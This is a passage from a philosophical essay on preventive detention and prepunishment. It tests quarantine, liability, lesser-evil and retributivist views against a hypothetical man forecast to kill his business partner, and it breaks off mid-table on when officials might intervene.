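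Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2023), in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, list three similarities that the comparison between a carrier and a criminal needs. Both threaten others, neither can avoid doing harm unless somebody restricts him, and neither deserves to suffer for it. Pereboom and Caruso also accept a principle of least infringement, under which the state must use the least restrictive measure that will protect the public. They write mainly about people who have already offended. But a past offence matters to self-defence only as evidence of danger, so their theory would seem to cover Marek too if a forecaster had equally good evidence about him.

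The obvious objection is that a carrier can infect people just by standing near them, whereas Marek would have to decide to kill. Douglas (2019) examines this objection at length in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, quoting Denise Meyerson's argument that detaining people for a threat they control denies them the opportunity to choose differently. Andrew von Hirsch likened such treatment to the way a trainer restrains circus animals because they cannot understand that harming people is wrong.

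Douglas compares quarantine with the detention of offenders who have already served all the punishment they deserve. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that these offenders have not lost any rights by committing their crimes. That assumption is controversial for offenders but plainly true of Marek, so in this respect the comparison fits him better than it fits them.

Several familiar differences between preventive detention and quarantine are matters of degree. Detention often does less good, carries more stigma, falls harder on disadvantaged people and may make detainees more dangerous. But Douglas points out that authorities also quarantine people who merely live where an epidemic is spreading, although each of them is unlikely to be infected. Healthy people may catch the disease from those confined with them and so become a danger to others. HIV carries a heavy stigma, and tuberculosis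 is more common among homeless people and immigrants.

He tests the claim about respect by trying several definitions of it. If respect means never treating a person as one would treat a dangerous animal, then a motorway's central barrier is disrespectful, because it would stop a driver and a runaway bull in the same way. If it means never acting on a prediction that people will behave badly, then a state disrespects the very rich when it concentrates on tax evasion by them. He finds no definition that condemns every case of preventive detention but spares measures like these.

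Douglas also imagines a woman called Arama, whom officials detain briefly while giving her talking therapy over a longer period. They must think she can respond to reasons, or they would not offer the therapy. They detain her because she may not respond in time.

This is a good answer to the claim that preventive detention always treats people as animals, but Douglas allows that detention may be disrespectful if it rests on traits for which a person is not responsible, such as age or sex. It therefore matters whether the 0.30 comes mainly from Marek's own words. Douglas also sets aside the idea that acting on a prediction is worse when it takes away someone's liberty than when it takes away a tax loophole, because he thinks disrespect lies in the official's motives, which might be the same in both cases. A critic could reply that this is a reason to look beyond motives.

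Farina and colleagues object to the comparison because doctors can test people for a virus and know when an incubation period ends, while judges have no test for how long an offender will remain dangerous. This objection is weaker against confining people than against keeping them confined, because doctors who quarantine a contact often don't know whether he is infected. If a traveller has a 5% chance of carrying a disease that would kill two other people, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths, compared with 0.30 for Marek. The forecast about Marek also has an end date, which most forecasts about offenders lack.

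A related objection is more serious at a forecast of 0.30. Self-defence is a right against people who pose a threat, and most of the thirty men in Marek's position do not pose one. Pereboom and Caruso could say that detaining all thirty would produce the best overall results, but Farina and colleagues note that Pereboom and Caruso have rejected that kind of reasoning elsewhere. A forecast of 0.99 would largely remove the difficulty.

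However probable the harm, Marek's capacity to respond to reasons would still pose a difficulty for the comparison with quarantine. For offenders who are not ill, Pereboom and Caruso favour therapy that works through this capacity. Farina and colleagues observe that such people do not resemble carriers, who cannot avoid spreading their disease. A defender of quarantine can concede this and appeal to the principle of least infringement. Since persuasion might stop Marek from killing, officials must try it before restraining him, unless they have good reason to think it would fail. A carrier does not need this protection, because persuasion cannot stop a virus from spreading.

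Relying on danger alone also has an odd consequence in cases of revenge. In 2004 Vitaly Kaloev killed Peter Nielsen, an air traffic controller he blamed for the mid-air collision that had killed his family. Kaloev had no criminal history and committed no crime after his release from prison. Farina and colleagues argue that the quarantine model gives the state no reason to confine someone like him once he has taken revenge. Pereboom would allow fines and short prison terms to deter others, but Farina and colleagues doubt that these would stop someone seeking revenge.

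Marek also has one grievance and one target. A state that detained people only for being dangerous might therefore hold him before the killing, when he has done nothing, and release him after it. This suggests that quarantine cannot replace criminal punishment, but it leaves open whether the state may use both.

### Liability to prevention

A person under attack may use force without waiting for a court, and the attacker cannot complain that he has not yet hurt anyone. Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, extends this idea from individuals to the state:

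1. Someone who culpably begins an attack makes himself liable to defensive force.
2. A responsible person who begins a course of criminal conduct is in a similar position, even if the harm is further off.
3. So the state may stop him, even if he does not yet deserve much punishment.

Ferzan bases restraint on what she calls "liability to preventive interference". She starts from the same gap as Morse. In her view, legislators who wanted to lock up dangerous people have stretched the criminal law to cover preparation and other early conduct that deserves little punishment or none. A separate power to prevent harm would let them deal with the danger without overstating how much blame people deserve.

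Liability also distinguishes between people whom quarantine would treat alike. Suppose that, of the thirty men, the ten who set out armed all mean to kill, and officers stop them all at the door. One would have turned back, so he is a false positive, but he can hardly complain that the officers did not wait to find out. The twenty who never set out would have a strong complaint if officers had detained them on the first day. Under Ferzan's view, a man's complaint depends on what he has done as well as on what he would have done next.

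Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, doubts that the state needs this third category between crime and civil commitment. In *Do We Need a "Third Way"?*, a reply to Ferzan, he argues that if a step towards harm is culpable enough to justify taking away someone's liberty, legislators can make it a crime and courts can punish it. He thinks punishment may serve prevention as long as the person deserves it, so a judge can sentence a man for what he did partly to keep him from doing harm.

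Blame and danger may call for different lengths of detention, which is a problem for this solution. A first step might deserve a week in prison while the danger lasts a year. Or it might deserve five years although the danger passes in an afternoon, perhaps because the intended victim has moved abroad. In both cases, a preventive power can match the length of detention to the danger. Husak could answer that someone who deserves a week in prison should not be held for a year, but Husak must then accept that the state will sometimes release people it has good reason to fear.

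One worry about a third category is that it might let officials avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial. In later work, Ferzan says the state should have to prove the culpable conduct beyond reasonable doubt. That requirement would protect people better, but it would also bring her proposal closer to the criminal process that Husak thinks is sufficient.

The dispute between them makes little difference to how officers may treat Marek during the month. If he sets out armed and means to kill, either view could let officers stop him, depending on which steps count as beginning an offence. On the first day, he has taken no such step. A forecaster might discover one, for example by finding a message in which he tries to hire a killer, and that could make him liable. But raising the figure from 0.30 to 0.99 without finding anything he has done would not change his liability.

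### Past offenders and the presumption of obedience

Alec Walen, another philosopher of law, thinks the relevant conduct can be further in the past. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), he argues that the state owes responsible people a presumption that they will obey the law. While the presumption holds, the state must rely on policing and the threat of punishment, and may not detain someone for long because of what he might do. A person who commits a sufficiently serious crime can forfeit the presumption, and Walen treats this loss as part of the punishment. The state may then detain him after his prison term if he is still dangerous. Ashworth and Zedner would similarly reserve such detention for people who have lost their right to be presumed harmless by committing a serious violent crime.

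An offender detained after his sentence ends will say that he has already been punished for his crime. In a passage from his book that Law & Liberty quotes, Corrado presents the problem as three attractive statements that cannot all be true: justice limits punishment to what people deserve, the state may detain people after their sentences, and such detention is punishment.

Walen can reject the last statement by saying that the loss of standing is the punishment and that this loss permits the later detention. That distinction means little unless the state holds the man in better conditions than a prisoner and releases him once the danger has passed. Morse calls the American laws for confining sex offenders after their sentences "blatantly punishment by other means". If the loss of standing is a punishment, it must also be proportionate to the original crime.

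Suppose a second man has the same grievance as Marek and the same 0.30 probability of killing the partner, but once served ten years for shooting a colleague. Walen's argument could allow officials to detain the second man for a long time, but not Marek. The partner might object that both men are equally likely to kill him. Walen would have to reply that everyone, including the partner, benefits from living in a state that presumes they will obey the law until they have seriously broken it.

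This presumption gives Marek limited protection because Walen applies it only to long detention. For periods under about six months, such as the month proposed for Marek, he would let the state weigh the benefits of detention against its drawbacks.

### Weighing the costs

Allen and Laudan (2011), in *Deadly Dilemmas III*, defend preventive detention by comparing what happens with and without it. Their general premise is that a government should count the harms it fails to prevent as well as those it inflicts. Their factual premise is that some identifiable people do more harm when free than detaining them does. They conclude that danger should influence both what counts as a crime and how long people spend in prison. They argue that serial offenders should serve longer terms because their records indicate that they are more likely to offend again.

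Allen and Laudan also argue that people should bear a greater risk of error when the state is preventing harm than when it is punishing it. If the police wrongly leave a man alone and he kills, stopping him could have saved the victim, whereas a court that wrongly acquits a murderer could not have saved his victim by convicting him.

In Allen and Laudan's view, much of the law already allows intervention before harm occurs. If an informant tells the police that a gang will rob a bank in two weeks, officers can arrest the gang for conspiracy without waiting for the robbery. Many American states ban possession of burglars' tools with intent to use them. Allen and Laudan also cite the legal scholar Markus Dubber's figure of at least 115 felony possession offences in New York.

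Allen and Laudan's argument relies heavily on figures about bail. From 1990 to 2002, people on bail or fugitives from bail made up about 13% of those arrested for homicide in large American counties, but only 0.12% of the country's adults. They estimate that denying bail to everyone with a violent charge or a violent record would save around 1,500 lives a year. The estimate assumes that most of those arrested were guilty and that most of the killings would not have happened if the killers had been in custody.

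Allen and Laudan calculate that about one in 152 people on bail for a violent crime is charged with a murder committed during that time. This is more than a hundred times the rate for an ordinary adult, but detaining everyone in this group would mean holding about 151 other people to prevent each alleged murder. Detention would prevent other crimes too, since about 15% of defendants on bail, by their estimate, commit an offence that leads to conviction. Even so, the policy would produce many false positives.

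Marek's 0.30 is about 46 times as high as one in 152. If the probability of murder were enough to justify denying bail to these defendants, it would more than justify detaining Marek. Yet Allen and Laudan reject a system in which police hold people without charge because they seem dangerous, and say that nobody "with the slightest respect for the rule of law" would support it. Their defence therefore covers people the state has charged or convicted, including those who have committed one of the early offences, but not Marek.

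They can justify this limit because they count the danger of an abusive government as a harm. A more accurate forecaster would reduce honest mistakes, but it would not by itself stop officials from misusing a power to hold people without charge. Someone who cares only about total harm would still have to weigh that danger against the partner's life in each case, and might decide to detain Marek.

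Paul Robinson, a scholar of criminal law, argues that most people obey the law because they think it is just, so a criminal court that confines people whom the community does not blame will weaken the law's moral authority. He would move such detention into a civil system. Allen and Laudan reply that ordinary people would hardly care which court had ordered it. They add that violent crime in the United States fell from 747 to 429 offences per 100,000 people between 1993 and 2009, while preventive sentencing was common, though they admit that crime has many causes. The figures also come from a period when courts mostly imposed preventive sentences on offenders, so they are weak evidence of how people would react if the police began detaining their law-abiding neighbours.

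#### Slobogin's conditions

Christopher Slobogin has worked since 2003 on what he calls a jurisprudence of dangerousness, which would let the state act on risk under strict conditions. The force used must be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and he suggests that confinement might need a probability of about one half. The state must use the least drastic means that will work and review each case periodically. Outside the criminal justice system, it may detain only people whom even the prospect of serious punishment is unlikely to influence, such as some people with psychosis. Marek might kill despite the penalty for murder, but that would not show that penalties never influence him.

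Slobogin also requires conduct. However accurate the prediction, the state may detain someone only if they have committed a crime or done something that poses an imminent risk of one. His example is a psychopath in a gang committed to defending its territory, who might be very likely to commit violence soon but could not be detained on those facts alone. Without this requirement, officials could intervene whenever they liked, often because of someone's genes, illness or poverty. Law-abiding people might also start avoiding harmless things that a forecaster associates with crime.

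Someone who cares only about consequences may ask why officials should follow this rule when breaking it would almost certainly save a life. The best reply is that the rule lets people know in advance how to stay free. Marek can avoid restraint by choosing not to set out armed, but he would have no way to avoid it if officials could restrain him for resembling people who do.

The requirement to use the least drastic means greatly changes the calculation. If officials detain thirty men like Marek for a month each, they save nine lives with thirty months of custody, or 3.3 months for each life. Many people would accept that. But a guard at the partner's door reduces the probability of murder from 0.30 to 0.02. Detaining Marek as well removes only the remaining 0.02, which means fifty months of custody for each additional life saved. Even if the forecast without intervention were 0.99 and a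 guard reduced it in the same proportion, detention would still take about fifteen months for each life. The reason to leave Marek free may therefore be the guard more than any doubt about the forecast. An official weighing custody against lives saved should ask how much detention adds to the next best measure.

Law & Liberty objects to making liberty depend on calculations like these at all, because once the merits of detention become a question of fact, officials can keep finding new groups whose detention the figures seem to justify.

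### Infringing a right and paying for it

Corrado tries to make sense of two conflicting ideas: that preventive detention of responsible people is sometimes the only solution to a grave social problem, and that it is never appropriate. A lesser-evil justification preserves part of each idea, because under it the state may detain Marek but still infringes his right to liberty by doing so.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a well-known example of this kind of justification. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. He is justified in doing this to save his life, but the owner has done nothing to lose his rights, so the hiker should pay him back.

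On this argument, Marek has a right not to be confined, but the state may infringe an innocent person's right if that is the only way to prevent a much greater harm to someone else. If detaining Marek is the only way to save the partner, the state may detain him, but it still owes him compensation. This is stricter than simply weighing harm against benefit, which would justify detention even if the benefit were only slightly larger.

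An opponent could say that this treats Marek's month as something the state can buy. A rich government might detain many people and pay them all, but no payment would restore Marek's reputation or let him attend a funeral he missed. Defenders of the lesser-evil argument can agree, because they do not think payment makes detention permissible. They require the state to show first that it had no milder way to prevent the killing.

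Schoeman and Corrado argued that people detained preventively should receive money, as Slobogin and Douglas note. Richard Lippke thinks compensating dangerous offenders is politically infeasible and doubts that the money would much improve their conditions. Slobogin prefers to offer treatment, which might also shorten the detention. These arguments don't apply well to Marek, who has no record. Voters who would refuse to pay a convicted rapist might be more willing to pay him. He may also have more use for his lost wages and a mediator in the dispute with his partner than for therapy.

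If officials detained all thirty men in Marek's position, the state would owe each of them money, including the nine who would have committed murder. On the first day, none of the nine has done anything that could cancel that debt, though paying them may seem perverse. Payment would also make the public bear some of the cost of its own safety, and it might persuade a finance ministry to look more carefully at the price of a guard.

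Comfortable conditions are another form of compensation. Saul Smilansky objects to the quarantine model, arguing that confinement pleasant enough to make up for the hardship would no longer deter crime. Caruso replies that countries with milder prisons, such as Norway, have less crime than the United States, though Farina and colleagues point out that other causes may explain the difference. The objection has little force in Marek's case so long as the state keeps ordinary prisons for murderers. He could spend the month locked in a good hotel, and the penalty for killing his partner would be as severe as before.

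### The grounds applied to Marek at 0.30 and 0.99

Suppose officials want to detain Marek on the first day, and a better forecast then raises his predicted probability of causing harm from 0.30 to 0.99 without revealing anything new that he has done.

| Ground | At 0.30 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Disputed, because he is probably no threat | Yes, if milder measures would fail |
| Liability to prevention | No | No |
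| Lost standing | No, though a short detention may depend on the costs | The same |
| Weighing costs alone | Perhaps, if nobody can guard the partner | Yes, unless a milder measure does nearly as well |
| Weighing costs, with conduct required | No | No |
| Lesser evil | Disputed, because he would probably kill nobody | Yes, if nothing milder would work, with compensation |

The better forecast strengthens the case for detention under quarantine, a simple weighing of harms, and the lesser evil, because each depends on how likely the harm is. It makes no difference under Ferzan's liability or Slobogin's conduct rule, which depend on what Marek has done. Those two verdicts would change on the last day if Marek set out armed to kill, even though the forecast is then 0.90, lower than 0.99. Under Walen's view, the better forecast matters only to the weighing he allows for short detentions.

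Suppose the predicted probability is 0.99, Marek has done nothing, and no guard or conversation would prevent the killing. People who require conduct before restraint can keep their rule and accept that the partner will probably die, as Morse accepts some loss of public safety. Or they can make an exception, as Husak is prepared to do when the stakes are high enough. The exception would be justified as the lesser evil, so the state would owe Marek compensation even if the forecast had been right, whereas it would owe him nothing if officers stopped him at the door on his way to kill.

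## Whether a certain forecast removes the objection

Anyone who would leave Marek free at 0.99 must object to something besides the risk of a mistake. Philosophers have mostly looked for that objection by discussing prepunishment, which means punishing someone for an offence before they commit it. In their examples, everyone knows the offence will happen, so if the punishment still seems wrong, doubt about the forecast cannot be the reason.

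### Algy's speeding ticket

The philosopher Christopher New started the debate in 1992 with his article *Time and Punishment*. In his example, Algy, a motorist in Alaska, intends to break the speed limit on a remote road at 10.31 the next morning. Radar covers the road, but the police do not patrol it and could not get there for hours. Algy radios Ben, a traffic policeman, and says he will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket before the offence, but will flee the country without paying if Ben waits until afterwards. Both men know that Algy will speed. In the version told in Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Ben takes a ticket bearing the next day's date to Algy's house, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it immediately. Algy speeds at 10.31 the next morning.

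New suggested that Ben might have done nothing wrong, and that "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" stop people from practising prepunishment. On this view, people don't know enough about the future to punish someone before an offence, but they may have no moral reason not to.

*The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)*, a 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out New's reasoning. New wanted to persuade retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve punishment and innocent people do not. Many retributivists believe that a crime upsets a moral balance and that punishment restores it. New compared this with buying a television, which a customer can pay for before or after delivery. On his account, Algy owes a punishment because he will commit the offence, while an innocent person owes nothing because he never will.

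New also considered whether Ben is fining Algy for planning to speed rather than for speeding. He replied that the ticket still seems unobjectionable if Ben charges the exact fine for speeding and enters speeding on Algy's record. Courts convict people of past crimes on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and New saw no reason why evidence about a future crime could not meet that standard.

Algy's cooperation may make the example seem more persuasive than it should. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, warns that people's intuitions might be distorted because Algy agrees and would otherwise escape punishment. In Kaiserman's version, from *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for one night, and Algy speeds the next morning after his release. Kaiserman prefers jail to a fine because a fine can look like a fee for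 permission to speed.

Even if New is right, his argument covers only crimes that go on to happen. If punishing Algy stops him from speeding, he has been punished for something he never did. New accepted this limit and gave the death penalty as an example of a punishment that would prevent the crime. His argument therefore does not support the camp in Dick's story, which holds people whose crimes never take place.

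### A chance that Algy will not take

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994. He accepted that prepunishment might be useful and that Ben might have enough evidence. In a passage that Kaiserman quotes, he objected that when Ben punishes Algy, Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity", which has gone by 10.32. Algy can decide to keep to the speed limit, even at the last minute, and Ben fails to respect him as someone capable of doing so.

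Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) reports three arguments that New gave in reply in 1995. He argued first that the state may punish corporations even though they are not moral agents as people are. He also argued that Ben respects Algy by taking him at his word, whereas waiting to see whether Algy backs down assumes that he has a weak will. Finally, he compared punishment with reward and saw nothing incoherent in a government honouring kamikaze pilots before they flew. The blog replies that harming people may require stronger justification than benefiting them, so even if it is acceptable to give people medals in advance, it may not be acceptable to jail them in advance.

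New's strongest answer was that if Ben knows Algy will not change his mind, giving him time to do so is "no more than an empty gesture". Kaiserman supports this with an example about a past crime. Suppose Algy sped yesterday and has a time machine that he will never use. In one sense he can still prevent the offence by going back and burning his car, but nobody thinks the police must wait in case he does. Kaiserman asks why Algy's ability to avoid a future crime should protect him if he will never use that ability either.

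A defender of Smilansky could reply that punishment requires a person to answer for an act. After the offence, a court can ask Algy why he sped. Before it, the court can only ask why he is going to speed, and his best response would be to decide not to.

### How far New's reasoning reaches

Daniel Statman thought that New should have taken his argument further. In *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* (1997), he argues that New's position makes most sense for someone who rejects moral luck, the idea that a person's blameworthiness can depend on things outside his control. Two men may fire at their enemies with the same intention, but a gust of wind makes one miss. Someone who thinks both men deserve the same blame should also doubt that blame depends on whether the occasion for a bad decision has arrived yet. A bad character would then be enough to deserve blame, and the state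 could punish people before they had formed any wrongful intention. Statman finds a similar view in the Talmudic idea that we might punish a child who has not yet sinned to save him from sinning later.

In *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, Tomlin (2015) explains that, on Statman's proposal, someone who will certainly commit murder in particular circumstances tomorrow deserves punishment for already being the kind of person who would murder in those circumstances. Tomlin doubts that this is prepunishment, because it punishes a present characteristic and uses the future crime only as evidence. The proposal would also apply to people who would commit murder in those circumstances but will never be in them.

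On this view, if Marek is going to decide to kill in the third week, he could deserve punishment on the first day, before the idea has occurred to him. A man who has never quarrelled with anyone could also deserve punishment, because he would have killed if a business partner had treated him as Marek's did. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the view.

New could avoid this result by tying the punishment to the future act. Tomlin describes a version in which Algy deserves nothing until he speeds, but pays in advance for what he will later deserve. Ben then creates an injustice by fining him, and Algy's offence corrects it. It is odd that justice would improve when Algy breaks the law, and Tomlin also worries that someone who has paid in advance might seem entitled to commit the crime. Kaiserman denies that paying in advance gives him this right, just as serving a sentence afterwards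 does not make a burglary permissible.

### Whether free will settles the matter

Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people can still act freely, and deserve blame, if determinism is true. Libertarians about free will deny this and think that people do have free will, so they reject determinism. In 2007 Smilansky used prepunishment to argue against compatibilism. Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

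1. Suppose that determinism is true and that officials can predict everything people will do.
2. According to compatibilists, a person who will commit a crime next week will do it freely and deserve punishment.
3. Officials already know that he will not change his mind, so they have no reason to wait.
4. So compatibilists have no strong principled objection to punishing him now.

According to Smilansky, common sense objects to intervening before a person acts even when the forecast is certain, because respect for persons requires giving the person until the last moment to refrain. Compatibilists usually claim that determinism makes no moral difference, so he thinks this objection refutes them.

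Beebee replies that perfect prediction causes the problem, whether or not determinism is true. Suppose people have libertarian free will but the police have a cheap and reliable time machine. The police travel forward, watch Smith commit a crime, then return and punish him before he commits it. Smith could, in the libertarian's sense, refrain from the crime, yet the police know that he will not. So libertarians, like compatibilists, must explain why the police should wait.

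Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering two reasons Smilansky might have for thinking that Algy's chance to desist is worthless. The first is that Algy *will not* take it. That would also be a problem for libertarians such as Robert Kane, who thinks that only a few "self-forming" choices must be undetermined. Other free actions can follow from the character that those choices created, and Algy's speeding might be one of them. The second is that Algy *cannot* take it. Many compatibilists would deny this, because they think that "Algy could have driven slowly" means something like "he would have driven slowly if he had chosen to", which can be true even if determinism is true. So the chance to desist protects Algy under both libertarianism and compatibilism, or under neither.

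Yaffe adds that determinism does not make a future crime already real. He defends his Actuality Principle, under which punishing someone for a crime is just only if that person actually commits it. Philosophers disagree about whether future events are part of the actual world now. Yaffe argues that because nobody knows who is right, a state that prepunishes risks punishing someone for a crime that is not actual, even if the crime is certain to happen. Some philosophers also deny that the past is actual, but he thinks common sense is enough to dismiss that doubt. Someone who believes that all times are equally real will find his caution about the future unnecessary.

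Officials do not need a theory of free will to decide what to do about Marek, because if the forecast is certain, they face the same question whether or not earlier events determine his choice.

### Attempted murder as prepunishment

Beebee also doubts that common sense rejects prepunishment. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and Britain also criminalizes preparing for terrorism. She suspects that many people support such laws because the laws stop attacks, and that these people see the offender's intentions and preparations mainly as evidence of what he would have done.

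Greene (2022) develops this argument with two stories in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*. In one, Dick's precogs report that John is plotting to murder his former wife, Joan, and agents arrest him at his flat for "future murder". In the other, John's friends report the plot, detectives follow him and arrest him as he approaches Joan's house with a gun, and a court convicts him of attempted murder. Greene argues that both sets of officers act because they believe John would have killed Joan if they had not intervened, and that the moral question depends on the quality of their evidence, regardless of whether it comes from friends or precogs.

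John's conviction may punish him for what he would have done, or for his intention and the steps he took. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, offers some support for the first interpretation. To convict someone of an attempt, it requires an intention and a "substantial step", such as lying in wait for the victim, but it gives a defence to someone who completely and voluntarily abandons the plan. It also generally grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime. Supporters of the second interpretation can say that John has already done wrong when he takes the step, but that punishing him is no longer appropriate if he gives up. Greene does not choose between the two interpretations, but he concludes that the first fits some real convictions, so philosophers who condemn all prepunishment would have to condemn those convictions too.

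This shows that prepunishment is less unusual than it sounds, but the step may be more than evidence. On Ferzan's account of liability, by approaching the house with a gun, John also gives up his complaint against the officers who stop him. On the first day, Marek has taken no such step and may not have formed an intention, so the law of attempt would not cover him on either interpretation.

### Threats that come too early

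Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, argues that prepunishment has a serious flaw even for consequentialists, who judge punishment by its results. In Greene's example, a company called MegaTech lets its employees take their own wages from a vault on Fridays. On Monday, predictors identify anyone who would steal that Friday, and the company fires them. An employee who keeps her job on Monday knows on Friday that she can steal without losing anything. The predictors foresee this and fire her on Monday, although even a small risk of punishment afterwards would have kept her honest.

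Greene calls people like her "grudgingly compliant". A state that replaced ordinary punishment with prepunishment would imprison them along with people whom no threat could stop. The grudgingly compliant could escape prison only by losing the desire to steal, or by arranging their lives so that they never had the opportunity.

The problem is smaller if the state keeps ordinary punishment alongside prepunishment. Suppose predictors catch 80% of would-be offenders, and detectives catch 10% of those who get through and offend. Together they punish 82%, but a person deciding whether to offend faces only a 10% risk. If predictors catch 10% and detectives 80%, the total is still 82%, but the person deciding faces an 80% risk and has a good reason to obey. Greene therefore recommends that states keep ordinary punishment much more reliable than prepunishment. States could also ignore predictions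 until someone takes a substantial step toward a crime. A man who would commit murder only if he had a gun would then have a reason not to buy one.

The MegaTech employee's situation resembles some well-known puzzles in decision theory, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of someone's choice. Under the two standard theories of rational choice, she should take the money once she knows she has kept her job. Under some newer theories, people in such cases should be honest, and Greene notes that people who followed these theories would respond to the threat. But a policy that relied on people adopting a disputed theory of rationality would be risky.

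### Answering the objections one by one

Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with prepunishment in principle. He tests each objection under the theory of punishment that the objection's supporters accept.

One objection is that people can deserve things only for what they have already done. He replies with the example of a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission. The soldier seems to deserve praise before he leaves. If he backs out at the last minute, many people would say he never deserved it, which suggests the praise was for the mission and not for volunteering.

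Another worry is that punishment might cause the crime. Suppose Jim jails Rosie for a future assault, and she is so angry that she assaults him when she gets out. Kaiserman finds this tragic but not incoherent, provided that Jim could predict the assault without knowing that he would punish her. Tomlin suggests a stricter rule, under which officials should prepunish only if the crime would happen with or without the punishment, so they would need two forecasts.

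Kaiserman also thinks that prepunishment can deter if the state keeps ordinary punishment and uses prepunishment only on people it could not punish later. Suppose it can punish 40% of murderers afterwards, another 20% only beforehand, and the rest never. Prepunishing the 20% raises the overall chance of punishment from 40% to 60%. Someone with a finger on the trigger knows that he is not in that 20%, so his chance of punishment is 40 in 80, or 50%. Kaiserman admits that the police could also produce this rise from 40% to 50% by sending the 20% a letter instead of jailing them. But he argues that the higher overall chance would still discourage people from letting resentments grow, long before they faced a decision to kill.

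Kaiserman's most surprising argument builds on Victor Tadros's view that wrongdoers acquire a duty to protect others, even at some harm to themselves. Suppose A is about to punch V today, and V knows that B will punch him tomorrow. Kaiserman thinks V may pull B into the path of A's fist, even if B does not yet intend any harm, because B will soon owe V protection. Many readers will think B can fairly object to being held to a duty he does not yet have. Kaiserman points out that in many jurisdictions, once it is clear that one party will break a contract, the other can sue for damages before the breach happens.

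Even so, Kaiserman's conclusion covers few real cases. It applies only if officials know beyond reasonable doubt that the crime will happen and that they could not justifiably punish the offender afterwards. But they cannot know that the crime will happen while they are still deciding whether to prevent it. In Algy's case, Ben might decide that permanent surveillance would be disproportionate to a speeding offence, give up on prevention and then consider punishment. It is hard to imagine officials reasoning this way about Marek, because a guard or a month's detention is not disproportionate to a murder.

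### What carries over to prevention

Preventively detaining Marek does not involve accusing him of anything, so he cannot object that it punishes an innocent man. Kaiserman says it isn't punishment, since there is no crime to punish. Lake opposes prepunishment but writes that if we can prevent a crime, "then by all means we should".

Yaffe notices that averting the crime makes prevention easier to justify but, for a retributivist, makes prepunishment worse, because the person never comes to deserve it. An official who detained Marek and called it advance punishment for murder would therefore lose his justification if the detention saved the partner. Yaffe also argues that certainty is not enough to justify prevention, because the case for harming someone to stop a wrong is often much weaker when the wrong is not imminent.

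But detention damages the chance to desist more than prepunishment does. In both versions of the speeding story, Algy is free at 10.31 and makes his choice. Ben disregards Algy's chance to desist but does not take it away. If officials hold Marek for the whole month, he never faces the choice. He could still renounce the plan in his cell, but he could not show he meant it by leaving his partner alone while free to attack him.

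The cases also differ in what is certain. Ben knows what Algy will do, whereas Marek's 0.99 is the probability that he will kill if nobody intervenes, and officials are still deciding whether to intervene. New's point about empty gestures applies to waiting but not to talking with Marek, because he might respond, and telling him the forecast could change what he does, as the paradox of predictability illustrates. Suppose the forecaster estimates a 0.99 probability that he will kill if everyone leaves him alone and 0.20 if an old friend visits him. The visit would then give him a real chance to desist, and officials would have no excuse for ignoring that chance and going straight to detention.

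### Why a foreseen choice might still matter

Suppose the predicted probability that Marek will act stays at 0.99 whatever anyone says to him. Someone who still thinks his chance to change his mind matters must explain why, given that he will almost certainly not take it.

One explanation is that a choice expresses the person who makes it. The forecaster can describe Marek before he decides, but Marek has not yet committed himself to the killing or rejected it. On Statman's proposal this would hardly matter, because the decision would only reveal the character he already has. If it were one of Kane's self-forming choices, it would help to create his character, and officials who detained him on the first day would prevent him from settling what kind of man he is. At 0.30 this is a serious loss, since in twenty-one cases out of thirty he would not have killed. At 0.99 he would almost certainly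 have chosen to kill, and the chance to express himself through murder has little claim to protection. (If self-forming choices really are undetermined, a forecaster who reasons from present evidence may seldom reach 0.99 about them.) This explanation therefore gives Marek less protection as the forecast rises, much as the fear of error does.

A different explanation is that people owe one another trust. Walen's presumption that responsible people will obey the law resembles this trust, since they don't have to earn it by proving that they are safe. If Marek's neighbours trusted him only while his predicted risk stayed low, they would be trusting the forecaster instead. But it is hard to sincerely trust someone not to harm his partner when you are certain that he will. People could still act as if they trusted Marek, by telling him what they fear, asking for his word and leaving him free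 to keep it. His partner may decide to take that risk for the sake of an old friendship, but officials have no right to take it for him. Trust therefore gives Marek a claim to an honest conversation, and perhaps to a guard at his partner's house instead of a cell, but it does not entitle him to have his partner left unguarded, even if the predicted risk is only 0.30.

A foreseen choice is still the person's own, and this explanation of the objection holds up best when the forecast is certain. Lake argues that even if others know Algy will speed, whether he does is still up to him, and punishing him beforehand treats him as an object. Lake admits that this is less clear when Algy already intends to speed and knows that he will. Beebee's time travellers can also watch Smith commit his crime without making it any less his. Likewise, a forecast of 0.99 would not make Marek any less responsible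 for what he decided. Officials would still have reason to tell him what they expected and listen to his answer, even if they thought it would change nothing.

However, Marek's claim to decide whether to become a killer does not entitle him to succeed in killing his partner. A guard at the partner's house can protect the partner while leaving Marek free to decide to stay at home. Detention on the first day also protects the partner, but it takes that decision away from Marek. Even at a probability of 0.99, he could complain that a guard would have been enough. If no guard would be enough, that complaint fails, and officials may be justified in detaining him as the lesser evil, though they would still have no right to treat him as a murderer.

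## Choosing how early to step in

Officials who would rather guard the partner than detain Marek still have to decide when to post the guard and when to do something more forceful. A killing usually comes after several stages, and at each one Marek has done more and has fewer decisions left to make.

| Stage | What Marek has done | What he can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Nothing, though he is angry and bears grudges | Whether to think of violence at all |
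| Thought | He has imagined killing his partner | Whether to form an intention |
| Stated intention | He has told someone that he will do it | Whether to begin |
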